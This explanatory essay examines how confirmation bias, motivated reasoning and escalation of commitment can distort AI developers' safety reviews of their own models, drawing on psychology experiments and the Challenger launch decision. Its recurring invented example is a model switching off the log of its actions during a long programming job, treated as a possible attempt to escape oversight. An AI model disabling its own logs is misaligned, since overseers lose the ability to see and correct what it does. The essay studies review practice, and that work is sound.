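# Confirmation bias in AI developers' safety reviews of their own models before release

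## What is confirmation bias, and where does it enter a safety review?

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, interpret and remember evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. Psychologists have studied it since the middle of the twentieth century, mostly in laboratory tasks with students, and have also described it in doctors, jurors, scientists and governments. It matters for artificial intelligence because a company's own staff do most of the pre-deployment review, which examines whether a new model is safe enough to use in the company's offices or release to the public. Some of these staff belong to the project team that built or trained the model. They have formed a view of the model over months of work, and now have to judge reports that something is wrong with it.

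In *Confirmation Bias*, a long review of the research, Nickerson (1998) uses the term for building a one-sided case without noticing, so it does not imply bad faith. An attorney who gathers only the facts that help a client knows the case is one-sided, but someone with confirmation bias believes they are weighing the evidence fairly. Nickerson wrote mainly about how people look for and interpret evidence; newer definitions, such as FORRT's glossary entry *Confirmation bias*, also include how they recall it.

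Confirmation bias is closely related to motivated reasoning, which is reasoning steered by the wish to reach a particular conclusion rather than an accurate one. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) describes how people who want a conclusion search their memory for beliefs and rules that support it, then put together a justification that they think would persuade a neutral observer. They don't realise that they have used only part of what they know, or that they might have argued the opposite if they had wanted a different conclusion. But if they can't find plausible reasons, they have to give the conclusion up. So a project team that hopes its model is fine needs plausible reasons to conclude that it is, and can usually find them in a test result with several possible explanations.

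Wishful reasoning and reasoning from prior belief overlap, and they are hard to distinguish in practice. Critics in the 1970s argued that in every supposed case of wishful reasoning, people could equally have drawn the flattering conclusion because their prior beliefs made it seem more likely. The same problem arises with a project team, which typically both believes in its model and wants it released.

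Confirmation bias is different from a conflict of interest, which is a fact about a person's incentives. An engineer whose bonus depends on a launch has a conflict of interest even if they judge the evidence well, and someone with nothing to gain can still judge it badly. Confirmation bias is also different from deliberate concealment, in which a person knows about a problem and hides it. Nickerson concedes that knowing and unwitting selection of evidence are hard to tell apart in practice, but the distinction affects what a company should do, because punishing liars does little to correct bias in people who sincerely believe they have been fair.

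### Wason's number task

The best-known experiment in the field gave its participants no reason to prefer one answer over another. Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, tested 29 psychology students one at a time. Each student was told that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule, and had to find the rule by writing down other sets of three numbers, with a reason for each choice. The experimenter said only whether each set fitted. The student announced a rule once they were highly confident of it. If the rule was wrong, the student carried on until they found the right one, gave up or passed 45 minutes.

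The rule to be found was any three numbers in increasing order. One 19-year-old tried 8, 10, 12, then 14, 16, 18, then 20, 22, 24, then 1, 3, 5. All four fitted, so she announced that the rule was that each number is two more than the last. She was wrong, but she could not have discovered this from more tests of the same kind, because every series that goes up by two is also in increasing order. She needed to try a series that broke her own guess, such as 2, 4, 7. Learning that it fitted the rule would have disproved her guess.

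Only six of the 29 got the rule right at their first announcement. Thirteen announced one wrong rule, nine announced two or more, and one never announced anything. The six tried an average of eight sets before announcing a rule, while those whose first rule was wrong averaged fewer than four. The six also tried more sets that clashed with the reasons they had written down than sets that agreed with those reasons, while the others tried roughly one clashing set for every four that agreed.

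After hearing that they were wrong, some students proposed nearly the same rule in new words. The 19-year-old next announced that the middle number is the average of the other two, then that the gaps are equal, then that one keeps adding the same number. She found the correct rule on her fifth try. Wason compared the habit of rewording a failed rule to magical thinking, in which a believer blames a failed spell on its pronunciation and keeps faith in the spell.

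This evidence comes from a small group of students and a puzzle designed to trap them. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argued against inferring a general failing from it. They said the students were using a "positive test strategy", which means checking a guess against cases where you expect it to hold. Whether that is a mistake depends on how the guess relates to the truth. Wason's students guessed a rule narrower than the real one, so every set that fit their guess also fit the real rule, and their tests couldn't reveal the error. Had the real rule been "consecutive even numbers", a student who guessed "going up by two" and tried 1, 3, 5 would have been told no and learned that the guess was wrong. Trying sets that broke the guess would have been useless in that situation, because they would have broken the real rule too.

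Klayman and Ha also showed that positive tests are often more likely to expose an error in a theory when the thing one is looking for is rare. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 prompts (the requests people type into a model) make a model misbehave. A team's theory predicts that 100 particular prompts will do so, and it is right about 60 of them. If the team tests a prompt from its list, it has a 40% chance of finding an error in the theory. If it tests one of the other 900, which include the 40 it missed, the chance is about 4%. In general, when a theory picks out about as many cases as actually have the property, positive tests are (1 − p)/p times as likely to expose an error as tests of the remaining cases, where p is the share of all cases with the property. That ratio is 9 here, and it would be 99 if only 1% of prompts caused misbehavior.

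So far this favours the students' habit, but the two kinds of test expose different errors. Testing prompts on the list can reveal only false alarms, whereas the 40 prompts that could hurt someone after release are all among those the team thinks are fine. Klayman and Ha made this point about a serious infectious disease, where missing a real case is the worse mistake, so it makes sense to re-examine people who tested negative. They also showed how to find such misses with less testing, by starting from known cases and checking whether the theory would have picked them out. In the example, 40 of the 100 prompts known to cause trouble would contradict the theory. Reports of a model misbehaving are known cases, and a team that dismisses them will need a great deal of random testing to replace them.

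Nickerson accepted that positive testing often works, but argued that when a positive test refutes a guess, it does so by luck, because people seldom pick a case in order to prove themselves wrong.

### How far the bias reaches

His review covers much more than number puzzles. In one experiment, people watched 60 coloured chips being drawn from an urn and had to say which of two urns it was. The first 30 chips favoured one urn and the next 30 favoured the other, so the evidence was balanced by the end. People still tended to favour the urn that the early chips had suggested. In another experiment, two groups watched the same video of a child taking a school test. Viewers rated her above her grade level if they believed her family was well-off and below it if they believed her family was poor. Mock jurors were more likely to remember statements that fit their verdict, including statements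 that nobody had made at the trial.

Scientific training doesn't obviously cure confirmation bias. Louis Pasteur was so sure that life does not arise spontaneously that he treated any experiment pointing the other way as flawed. Robert Millikan, who won a Nobel Prize partly for measuring the charge of the electron, published 58 of his 107 observations and left out those that didn't fit. These cases deserve less weight than experiments on confirmation bias, since anyone who searches history for stubborn scientists will find some. But Pasteur's case is useful because he was right, which shows that confirmation bias can make people surer of a true belief than their evidence allows. Similarly, even if a model turns out to be safe, its reviewers may have judged it badly.

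Nickerson doubted that science owes its success to scientists criticising their own ideas. He credited rivals, who are keen to show that someone else's hypothesis is false. None of his evidence comes from AI companies, but it raises the question of who tries to disprove a company's conclusions when it reviews its own model.

### The path of a safety issue

A safety issue is a reported behaviour, capability or gap in testing that might make a model unsafe to release. Car electronics and aircraft software have engineering standards that set how rigorous the checking must be for a given level of risk. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) found no such standard for the most advanced AI models, which leaves developers to decide for themselves how much checking is enough. Companies therefore handle safety issues differently, and the division of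 labour below is only a typical one. In an invented example, a model working on a long programming job switches off the log that records its actions.

Someone has to report the missing log. This is usually a staff member who runs safety tests or a red-teamer (a person who attacks a model on purpose to find its weaknesses), though an engineer on the project team or an outside tester may notice it first. An engineer who already thinks the model is well behaved may blame a software glitch and never report it.

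Evaluation staff or the project team itself then usually test it, since they know best how to reproduce the behaviour. A tester who suspects a glitch can repeat the mistake of Wason's students by repairing the logging software, running the job again and closing the matter when the log stays on. But the log might well have stayed on in that run even if the model does sometimes switch it off deliberately. A better test would look for something that the glitch theory rules out, such as the log going off when the software is known to be working.

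Next, a safety or risk team commonly rates how serious the finding is, relying on the project team for technical advice. A missing log can look like a quirk or an attempt to escape oversight, and the evidence at this stage rarely shows which it is.

When a review finds a problem, the developer has to choose a response. Safety staff and the project team generally propose one, with input from product managers. The developer can fix the model, restrict what it may do or who may use it, delay the release, disclose the problem, or accept the risk. Some of these options are much more burdensome than others, and a person who wants to avoid a delay has a reason to revisit the severity rating.

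Finally, the company's executives decide whether and when to release the model. Barrett and colleagues note that they may have a limited technical background. They are unlikely to rerun the tests and instead work from a summary, sometimes in the form of a safety case (a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use). By then, an engineer's hunch about a glitch may read like a finding. Barrett and colleagues call developers' blind spots about their own systems "inevitable" and want challengers from inside and outside the company to look for flaws. They assume these blind spots exist and don't measure them, but the psychology research makes that assumption reasonable.

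### Weighing one report

Suppose reviewers put the chance of a serious fault at 10%, then receive a report that is four times as likely to appear if the fault is real as if it isn't. With that ratio, which statisticians call the likelihood ratio, the report should raise their estimate to about 31%.

Suppose that of 100 models like this one, 10 have the fault and 90 do not, and that 80% of the faulty models and 20% of the sound ones would produce such a report. That makes 8 reports from faulty models and 18 from sound ones, so a model with a report against it has an 8 in 26 chance of being faulty, or about 31%. The calculation is quicker in odds. The report is four times as likely for a faulty model, so it multiplies the starting odds of 1 to 9 by four. The result is 4 to 9, which is again about 31%.

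A team might instead treat the report as only 1.5 times as likely if the fault is real as if it isn't. Its odds then rise from 1:9 to 1.5:9, a chance of about 14%. The team can truthfully say it took the report into account, since its estimate went up. But an estimate of one in seven makes it easier to list the fault as something to watch, whereas the correct estimate of nearly one in three would make it hard to release the model. The gap grows as reports accumulate. After three independent reports of the same strength, the estimate should be about 88%, but this team's would be about 27%.

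Reviewers can also err in the other direction. A reviewer who hears that 80% of faulty models produce such a report, and concludes that this one is 80% likely to be faulty, ignores how rare the fault was to begin with. Roy-Stang and Davies (2025), in *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts*, note that people tend to give such starting rates too little weight.

The figure of 1.5 might come from a common error that Nickerson describes, in which people ask how well the evidence fits the belief they favour without asking how well it fits the alternative. A team that thinks its model is sound asks whether a sound model could have produced this report. The answer is nearly always yes, but the team can't judge what that means until somebody asks how much more often a faulty model would produce the same report.

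But 1.5 may be the right number. If the test behind the report has a long record of false alarms, a careful reviewer should give the report little weight. Reviewers are biased only when the weight they give evidence depends on whether it is welcome. For example, they may reason that the model is probably fine, so the report is probably mistaken and deserves little weight. This counts the team's confidence in the model twice, because the 10% already reflects it. Pasteur did much the same when he took an unwelcome result as proof of a bad experiment.

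The effect is easiest to see when good and bad news arrive together. Suppose the team receives the alarming report and an equally strong clean test result, one that is four times as likely if the model is sound. The two should cancel out and leave the chance that the model is dangerous at 10%. If the team gives the clean result its full weight but treats the report as only 1.5 times as likely if the model is dangerous, it ends at odds of 1 to 24, or 4%, which is less than half the estimate it started with.

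Confirmation bias is hard to spot from a single decision. A reviewer who dismisses an alarming result because it rests on twelve test runs may be right to do so. A better check is whether anyone raised the same objection to the last reassuring result that rested on twelve runs. Checking unwelcome results harder than welcome ones, called asymmetric scrutiny, can bias a review even when every individual objection is sound.

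## How does a project team come to discount a concern about its own model?

A project team that wants its model to be sound still has to account for its test results. Kunda argued that people give up a conclusion they want when they can't find reasons for it, and an experiment she ran with Klein in 1989 gives some idea of how far they can still discount unwelcome evidence. The participants expected to play a history trivia game, and saw that a man had a perfect score on a sample of it. Some expected him to be their partner and others their opponent. His future opponents rated his ability lower than his future partners did, though still above average, since nobody could overlook a perfect score. They also thought that luck played a larger part in the game and that the average student was better at it, which made his score less impressive.

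Engineers who hear that their model switched off its log can't deny that it happened, but they can say that it was a one-off, or that any model would have done it in that setup. They also choose what to test next and how long to keep testing, so they have some control over the evidence they will later have to explain.

### Framing the question and choosing tests

Someone first has to turn the report into a question that a test can answer. If the team asks whether the logging software failed, it will inspect the software. If the team asks whether the model turns off logs that get in its way, it will test the model on tasks that logging slows down. Asking about the software is reasonable, but the team may find a bug there and learn nothing about the model, which could also be turning off logs.

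The tests people think of depend partly on the answer they want. Dawson, Gilovich and Regan (2002), in *Motivated reasoning and the Wason selection task*, used another of Wason's puzzles. In the usual version, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The player has to pick the cards that could disprove the rule. The right cards are A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Many people pick A and 4, but nothing on the back of the 4 could break it. Dawson and colleagues gave some participants a rule that implied they would die early. As predicted, people who wanted a rule to be false did better at the puzzle.

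People who would normally overlook the test that could disprove a claim can find it when they dislike the claim. A project team will probably be better at thinking of tests that could refute "the model hides its actions" than tests that could refute "the logging software has a glitch". The glitch theory then survives partly because the team gave it easier tests.

A team can also discount a concern by interpreting a vague word in its own favor. Kunda describes research by Dunning, Meyerowitz and Holzberg, which found that most people think they are better than average mainly on qualities such as sensitivity, which they can define to suit themselves. The effect shrank when people had to use a specific definition. "Deliberately" is similarly vague when a team asks whether a model deliberately evaded oversight. If nobody has defined the word beforehand, the team can choose its meaning after seeing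 the results.

### How hard the team tries to produce the behaviour

Developers use "elicitation" to mean drawing out a behaviour or ability a model may have. It can involve rewording prompts, giving the model better tools, or training it further for the test. A half-hearted attempt can easily miss a real fault.

If the model switches off its log in 1% of long programming jobs, a team that runs ten such jobs has about a 10% chance of seeing the behaviour. Running a hundred jobs would raise the chance to 63%, and running about 300 would raise it to 95%. A team that runs ten jobs can truthfully report that the problem did not recur, but it would get the same result about nine times out of ten even if the fault were real.

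How many test runs seem enough may depend on how tiresome the runs are. In an experiment by Sanitioso and Kunda, people decided how many sports contests they would want to watch before predicting the athletes' ranking at the end of the season. Only those who expected each contest to take a lot of effort believed that several contests were a better guide than one. Kunda thinks this belief was convenient, because if every extra contest adds a great deal of information, a few will do. She acknowledges that the experiment could not rule out that these people had simply thought harder about the problem.

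No one seems to have published an experiment on whether AI developers put less effort into eliciting behaviour they would rather not find. One rough test would be to compare how many prompts and tools staff try when looking for such behaviour with how many the same staff try when they want a high score on a coding test.

### Choosing which results to recheck

In a 1992 study, the psychologists Ditto and Lopez told people they were being tested for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each person wetted a test strip with saliva and watched for it to turn green. Some believed green meant they had the deficiency, and others believed it meant they were healthy. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. Those who hoped for green waited much longer before accepting the result, according to a summary by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert in Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision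 Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*. Ditto and Lopez also found them more likely to repeat the test.

It is sensible to want to be sure before believing you are ill, but the people who got good news had just as much reason to doubt the strip, and they accepted it more quickly.

The effect of this habit on a safety review depends on how often the test is wrong. Suppose that on every run, a test has an 80% chance of flagging a faulty model and a 10% chance of flagging a sound one, regardless of earlier results.

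If the team repeats the test only after an alarm, and counts the alarm only if it recurs, it catches a faulty model 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and wrongly flags a sound one 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). If the team instead repeats the test only after an all-clear, and counts any alarm, a faulty model gets through only by passing twice. That happens 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2), so detection rises to 96%. A sound model also has to pass twice, which it does 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), so false alarms rise to 19%.

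The table applies these rates to 1,000 models, of which 100 are faulty.

| What the team repeats | Faults caught | Faults missed | False alarms | Extra tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80 | 20 | 90 | 0 |
| Alarms only | 64 | 36 | 9 | 170 |
| All-clears only | 96 | 4 | 171 | 830 |

The choice of which results to recheck therefore affects which kind of error becomes more common. Compared with testing once, rechecking alarms misses 16 more faults and avoids 81 false alarms, while rechecking all-clears catches 16 more faults and adds 81 false alarms. Since 81 is about five times 16, rechecking alarms is better here if a missed fault does less than five times the harm of a false alarm, and rechecking all-clears is better if it does more. This ignores the effort of the extra tests, which is much greater for all-clears. A false alarm might delay a release by a few weeks, and some missed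 faults would do far more than five times as much harm. A team that rechecks alarms because it seems like ordinary care is accepting more missed faults in exchange for fewer false alarms, perhaps without ever discussing it.

A team that writes "did not reproduce" and goes back to its original estimate is also making a mistake, because an alarm that fails to repeat is still some evidence of a fault. Of the 1,000 models, 16 faulty ones and 81 sound ones would produce an alarm followed by an all-clear. A model with that record has a 16 in 97 chance of being faulty, or about 16%, compared with 10% before anyone tested it.

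In practice, repeated tests are seldom independent. If the team uses the same grading script each time, a bug in the script can cause the same false alarm again. If it uses the same prompts, it will keep missing a fault that those prompts don't trigger. In the extreme case, the second run always matches the first, and rechecking leaves the rates at 80% and 10%.

### Reading an ambiguous result

The best-known evidence that people judge research by its conclusion comes from *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979). The researchers surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and picked 48 with firm views on capital punishment, half in favour and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that capital punishment deters murder and the other finding that it doesn't. One study followed murder rates over time and the other compared states.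 They varied which method went with which conclusion, so a preference for one method could not explain the results.

The students rated how well the researchers had done each study, on a scale from −8 to 8. Supporters of capital punishment gave an average of 1.5 to the study that favoured their view and −1.6 to the other. Opponents gave the same two studies −2.1 and −0.3, respectively. The students had respectable reasons for their criticisms, such as too small a sample or an uncontrolled variable, but they applied these standards more strictly when they disliked the conclusion.

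The students had first seen only a card with each study's result, and both groups moved a little towards what the study had found. A second card then described the method and gave criticisms of it. Supporters of capital punishment had moved 0.7 points against it when they learned the unwelcome result, but after the second card they reported that the same study had moved them 0.7 points in favour. Kunda interprets this to mean that people refute unwelcome evidence when they can and otherwise believe it. In a safety review, the project team often knows the details of the test better than anyone, and can supply the criticisms itself.

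Later researchers have confirmed one finding of this experiment and disputed another. Guess and Coppock (2020) repeated it online with 118 people in 2014. Supporters rated the study that agreed with them 3.2 points above the one that didn't, and opponents favored the study on their side by 2.8 points. The gaps in the original were 3.1 and 1.8. However, Lord and colleagues had also claimed that reading mixed evidence drove the two sides further apart. They relied on the students' own reports of how their views had changed, and every student read both studies, so there was no comparison group. When Guess and Coppock randomly gave people different amounts of evidence for each side, both supporters and opponents moved in the direction of the evidence. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, also found that mixed evidence seldom made moderate views more extreme.

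This is fairly good news for safety reviews, because an engineer who criticizes an alarming result may still become more worried by it. But the criticisms go into the written assessment, so an executive who reads it will learn that the test was weak and may never hear that the engineer was worried.

The amount of criticism a test receives is a poor guide to its quality. *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996) reports two experiments in which people spent longer on arguments that clashed with their beliefs, tried harder to refute them and then judged them weaker. Most tests have some flaws, so a team that spends a week on one result and an hour on another will usually find more flaws in the first.

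People can also accept a result but play down how much it matters. Kunda describes two studies from the 1980s in which researchers gave students a laboratory test for an invented enzyme deficiency. Students who were told they had the deficiency rated it as less serious, and the test as less accurate, than other students did. Reviewers make the same two judgements when they decide how severe a safety issue is and whether to trust the test that found it. Kunda adds that a healthy student may have good reason to doubt such a diagnosis, so wishful thinking isn't the only explanation.

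People may also remember a valid argument only when it helps them. Ginossar and Trope asked people how likely it was that a cab in a hit-and-run accident was green, given a witness who said so and the share of cabs that were green. People typically ignore that share, but those who answered as though they were the green cab company's lawyer used it, and gave much lower estimates when green cabs were rare. They were right to use it, just as a project team is right to point out that serious faults are rare. But the team should also consider how rare such faults are when it decides how much a clean result adds.

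### Deciding when to stop

Ditto and Lopez also asked people to judge a student's intelligence by turning over cards, one at a time, that contained damning information about him. They could stop as soon as they reached a firm conclusion. According to Decision Science News, people who liked the student kept turning over cards in search of something good, while people who disliked him stopped after a few.

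A team that reruns a test until it likes the result can eventually get that result from almost any model. In the earlier example, a faulty model passes the test 20% of the time, so it has a 67% chance of passing at least once within five runs and an 89% chance within ten. Few teams would do this so crudely. More likely, the team fixes something in the setup after each failed run. Each failure then has its own explanation, and the final passing run looks like the first proper test.

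Barrett and colleagues suggest that a numerical estimate of confidence in a safety case could help a developer decide when it has done enough checking, though they found such estimates hard to produce. Without an agreed stopping point, the release date may determine when checking stops. That could shorten the testing and also worsen the team's reasoning, since several common errors of judgement grew in experiments cited by Kunda when people had to decide quickly.

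### The case for the team

Project teams have good reasons to be sceptical of alarms. With the test described above, 90 of the 170 first-round alarms come from sound models. If only one model in 100 were faulty, 99 of every 107 alarms would be false. A team that treated every alarm as real would waste most of its time, and staff who have seen many false alarms may stop paying attention to new ones. The team also knows things that an outsider doesn't. For example, it may know that the logging software fails whenever a disk fills up, and it can check whether the disk was full.

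Some psychologists defend extra scrutiny of surprising results as good reasoning, because a new study that contradicts a large body of evidence is more likely to have gone wrong. *Acceptance of anomalous research findings* argues that people should ask for more evidence before believing that an implausible treatment works. In its experiment, 600 people read a news article about a new psychotherapy for weight loss. Explaining why the treatment was implausible made readers less likely to believe far-fetched results.

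A project team can reasonably discount a concern about its model if the model has already passed many good tests. But the tests have to be relevant to the concern. For example, a hundred short tasks completed without problems are a poor guide to how the model behaves on long ones.

Prior evidence doesn't fully explain why people discount a concern, either. Kunda had men and women read an article claiming that caffeine was risky for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine, and so faced the most risk if the article was true, were less convinced than women who consumed little. If heavy consumers' existing beliefs about caffeine had caused this gap, it should also have appeared among men, but it didn't. The gap also disappeared among women when the article described the risk as minor.

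### Does expertise protect against the bias?

There is little evidence on this, and there seems to be no good experiment on engineers judging a system they built themselves. Developers still rely on their staff's judgement, as Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did when it surveyed its employees about Claude Opus 4.6.

Bryant (2020) writes that, in earlier research, being good with numbers gave people no advantage on problems that invite motivated reasoning. The bias isn't always large, though. In the first study in *Motivated reasoning about climate change*, people interpreted tables that compared cities with and without stricter rules on emissions. The correlation between their attitude to such rules and the direction of their bias was only 0.09, so attitudes accounted for less than 1% of the variation. Relatively few participants opposed the rules, so the study may have understated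 the effect.

Kunda's theory implies that knowledge could make the bias worse, because it gives people more reasons to choose from. Several experiments have found that people like someone more if they expect to go on a date with them. In an experiment by Omoto and Borgida, this effect disappeared when participants learned only trivial facts about the other person, such as tastes in food and colours. Kunda takes this to mean that wishes distort a judgement only when people have enough material to build a case. The people who trained a model have more such material about it than anyone else.

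Even if experts are better at telling a good test from a bad one, they can still be biased. Sherman and Kunda gave people a detailed description of a study on caffeine and disease. Readers with a reason to dislike its finding could tell the stronger parts of its methods from the weaker ones, but they rated the methods less sound than other readers did. An engineer could likewise rank a test's strengths and weaknesses correctly and still be too hard on the test as a whole.

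Wanting to get the answer right may not be enough to prevent bias either. Kunda found good evidence that people reason more carefully when they want to be accurate and have no stake in the answer. But she suspected that people who also want a particular answer would put some of that extra care into defending it, especially if being wrong would have serious consequences. When she wrote, nobody had seriously tested this.

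Experts can also be too suspicious. Psychologists use symptom validity tests to detect patients who fake their symptoms. According to *Experts’ Failure to Consider the Negative Predictive Power of Symptom Validity Tests*, experts overlook the evidence that a negative result provides against faking. A red-teamer who is sure that a model has a hidden fault could likewise overlook the evidence that a clean test result provides against one.

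Cusimano and Lombrozo (2023), in *People recognize and condone their own morally motivated reasoning*, found that people can know they are favouring a belief for moral reasons and think they are right to do so. Kunda's view that people fail to notice their own bias may therefore not always be true. An engineer who believes a model will help sick people might knowingly give it the benefit of the doubt, and a warning about unconscious bias would do little to change that engineer's mind.

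### How far the experiments carry over

Some differences between the laboratory and an AI company should make the bias weaker at the company. Lord and colleagues chose students with strong opinions on a moral question, and an engineer probably cares less about what caused a missing log. An engineer can also run another test to settle the matter, which the students couldn't do, and has colleagues who may object to a bad excuse.

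Other differences suggest the opposite. The students had little to lose by changing their minds, but an engineer may have spent a year on the model. People often persist with a project because of what they have already put into it (escalation of commitment). Lord and colleagues also gave the students a list of criticisms, so their experiment couldn't show whether people would think of criticisms unprompted. Sherman and Kunda's experiment suggests that people do some of this unaided, since readers who disliked the finding listed fewer strengths when asked what was good about the study.

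The tendency to rate evidence by its conclusion has appeared in groups as different as Stanford students in the 1970s and people online in 2014. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) also found a substantial effect when people read essays on two controversial issues. Engineers probably share this tendency, but ratings of research on capital punishment don't show how strong it is among them. A company could measure it from its own test logs by comparing how often its staff reran alarming results and reassuring results of the same quality.

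## What pulls leaders towards release when a concern is open?

Executives, like the project team, have their own reasons to favour release. They approved the model's budget, they may have promised customers a date, and a delay is certain to cost money while the harm may never happen. They can therefore dismiss a concern even after the project team has accepted it.

### Escalation of commitment

Money that a company has already spent on a model shouldn't affect what it does next. Suppose it has spent $100 million and needs another $20 million to fix a fault. It should fix the fault if the fixed model would earn $50 million, but drop the model if it would earn only $15 million, because the $100 million is gone either way. In escalation of commitment, people let the money already spent sway them anyway.

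In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, Staw (1976) asked 240 business students to play the finance chief of a struggling company. Some chose which of two divisions would get $10 million for product development, while others learned that someone else had already chosen. All the students then saw five years of results, in which either the chosen division had recovered and the other kept losing money, or the reverse. Finally, each student divided another $20 million between the two divisions.

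Students who had chosen the division themselves and seen it do poorly gave it about $13 million on average. The other three groups gave the chosen division between $8 million and $9.5 million. Putting money into a struggling division can be reasonable, since it might recover, but students who saw the same poor results should have given it similar amounts, whoever had made the first choice. Staw thought the responsible students were trying to justify their earlier decision.

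Attempts to repeat this experiment have had mixed results. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, gave a Polish translation of the story to 365 people, who put more money into the division that was doing well, regardless of who had made the first choice. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support for Staw's result. Martens and Orzen (2021), in *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, found that people reacted differently to bad news when it meant a financial loss and they had made the original investment.

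Staw asked the students who made the first choice to write down their reasons. Białek and colleagues dropped this step because they thought it confused the comparison. Staff at an AI company often justify their choices in writing, in budget requests and launch plans, so Staw's version may be closer to their situation.

Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey (2009), in *Preference-based escalation*, suggested a cause closer to confirmation bias. People usually choose a project because they think it is the better one, and they may still think so after bad results. Someone who inherits a project they would have chosen themselves may persist with it just as long. If so, a company gains little by replacing the executive who approved a model with an equally enthusiastic colleague.

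Experienced executives seem to have the same problem as business students. Boulding, Morgan and Staelin ran experiments with senior executives for *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* (1997) and found a strong tendency to keep failing new products going. They also tested five remedies. Better information didn't help much, and neither did asking executives to set their own stopping rule at launch. Bringing in a new person to decide whether to stop worked best, followed closely by committing executives in advance to a ready-made rule, but no remedy removed the bias completely.

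This suggests that giving leaders more test results may not solve the problem. The failure of self-set rules also matters because AI developers largely write their own. The executives may have set lenient rules or found reasons to ignore them.

Barton, Duchon and Dunegan (1989) tested the idea of bringing in a new decision-maker in a working organisation and found conditional support for it. Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, had some success with setting minimum targets and with judging people on how they reached a decision instead of how it turned out. They also found that people gave up a losing project more easily when failure was less threatening to them.

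Failure can be threatening partly because other people admire persistence. In *Staying the Course*, Dorison, Umphres and Lerner report experiments with 3,888 people, in which observers trusted decision-makers who stuck with a failing course and gave them 29% more money than they gave those who didn't. An executive who cancels a launch may lose standing even if the evidence supports the decision.

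All these experiments measured willingness to continue a project, not willingness to release a model with an open concern. An executive committed to a model might willingly fund three more months of repairs. Commitment makes a hasty release more likely when leaders are attached to the launch date or to the belief that the model is already sound.

### The night before the Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets, and hot gas escaped through it. Rubber seals less well when it is cold, and the temperature at launch was about 31°F, just below freezing.

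The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued for a delay in a three-hour teleconference with NASA staff. They recommended waiting until the O-rings were at least 53°F, the temperature on the coldest flight so far. Gas had leaked past the rings on that flight, but it had also leaked on a flight at 75°F, and NASA managers doubted that the data showed cold was to blame. One of them, Lawrence Mulloy, asked if Thiokol wanted him to wait until April.

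Thiokol's managers asked to talk privately, and in the half hour or so that followed, engineers Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson kept arguing against a launch. A senior manager then told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers decided without the engineers to recommend launching, and one of their written reasons was that the temperature data were inconclusive.

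The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident called the decision to launch "flawed". It concluded that managers at Thiokol, a NASA contractor, had changed their minds and recommended the launch at NASA's urging, against the views of their own engineers, to accommodate a major customer.

### Counting the flights without damage

Seven earlier flights had O-ring damage from hot gas, at temperatures of 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F. The people on the teleconference discussed only flights with damage, and someone who looks only at those could reasonably conclude that damage happens in all sorts of weather. The Commission's report graphs the damaged flights alone and then all flights, and the second graph gives a very different impression.

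Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989), in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*, analysed the 23 earlier flights whose boosters NASA had recovered.

| Temperature at launch | Flights with O-ring damage | Flights without damage |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 0 |
| 66°F or above | 3 | 16 |

All four cold flights had damage, compared with three of the 19 warmer ones. (The Commission counted three out of 20, because it included a flight whose boosters sank before anyone could inspect them.) If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage is 7/23 × 6/22 × 5/21 × 4/20, or 1 in 253. That somewhat overstates the evidence, since people who divide the flights into cold and warm after seeing the results may pick the division with the clearest pattern, but the evidence is still much stronger than the engineers' case sounded that night.

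Dalal and colleagues estimated that a shuttle launch at 31°F had at least a 13% chance of a catastrophic O-ring failure, and that waiting for 60°F would have cut this to about 2%. No shuttle had flown below 53°F, so the 13% estimate extends a trend well beyond the data. The University of Waterloo uses the introduction to Dalal and colleagues' paper to teach statistics students the danger of judging a trend from part of the data.

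One of the damaged flights took place at 75°F, so damage didn't happen only in the cold. But cold could still make damage more common, and checking this required comparing the damaged flights with the undamaged ones.

Reviewers of an AI model can easily make the same mistake. Suppose staff report eight programming jobs in which a model switched off its log, four long and four short. If the model did 20 long jobs and 400 short ones, it switched off the log in 20% of the long jobs and 1% of the short ones. Reviewers who saw only the incident reports could wrongly conclude that length is irrelevant. The reports don't include the uneventful jobs, so somebody has to count those separately.

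### Who has to prove what

Boisjoly told the Commission that the engineers had to prove "beyond a shadow of a doubt" that the launch was unsafe. Normally, he said, a contractor had to show that its equipment was ready. When NASA asked him to put numbers on his concern, he couldn't. Dalal and colleagues estimated that the O-rings would probably have held, so even a perfect analysis would have made it impossible to call the launch safe without proving that it would fail.

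The burden of proof can decide the outcome even when everyone agrees on the evidence. Take the AI model whose chance of a serious fault was about 31% after one alarming report. The company can't release it if the project team has to show that the chance is below 5%, but can if the person who objects has to show that a fault is more likely than not. To block the release in that case, the objector would need a second independent report of the same strength, which would raise the estimate to 64%.

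The burden of proof can shift from the team to the objector without anyone announcing it, for example when a chairperson opens a meeting by asking if there is any reason not to go ahead. Meeting that burden is harder for the objector than for the team, which has the computers, the access to the model and the staff to run more tests. An objector with little time or computing power may be right but unable to prove it.

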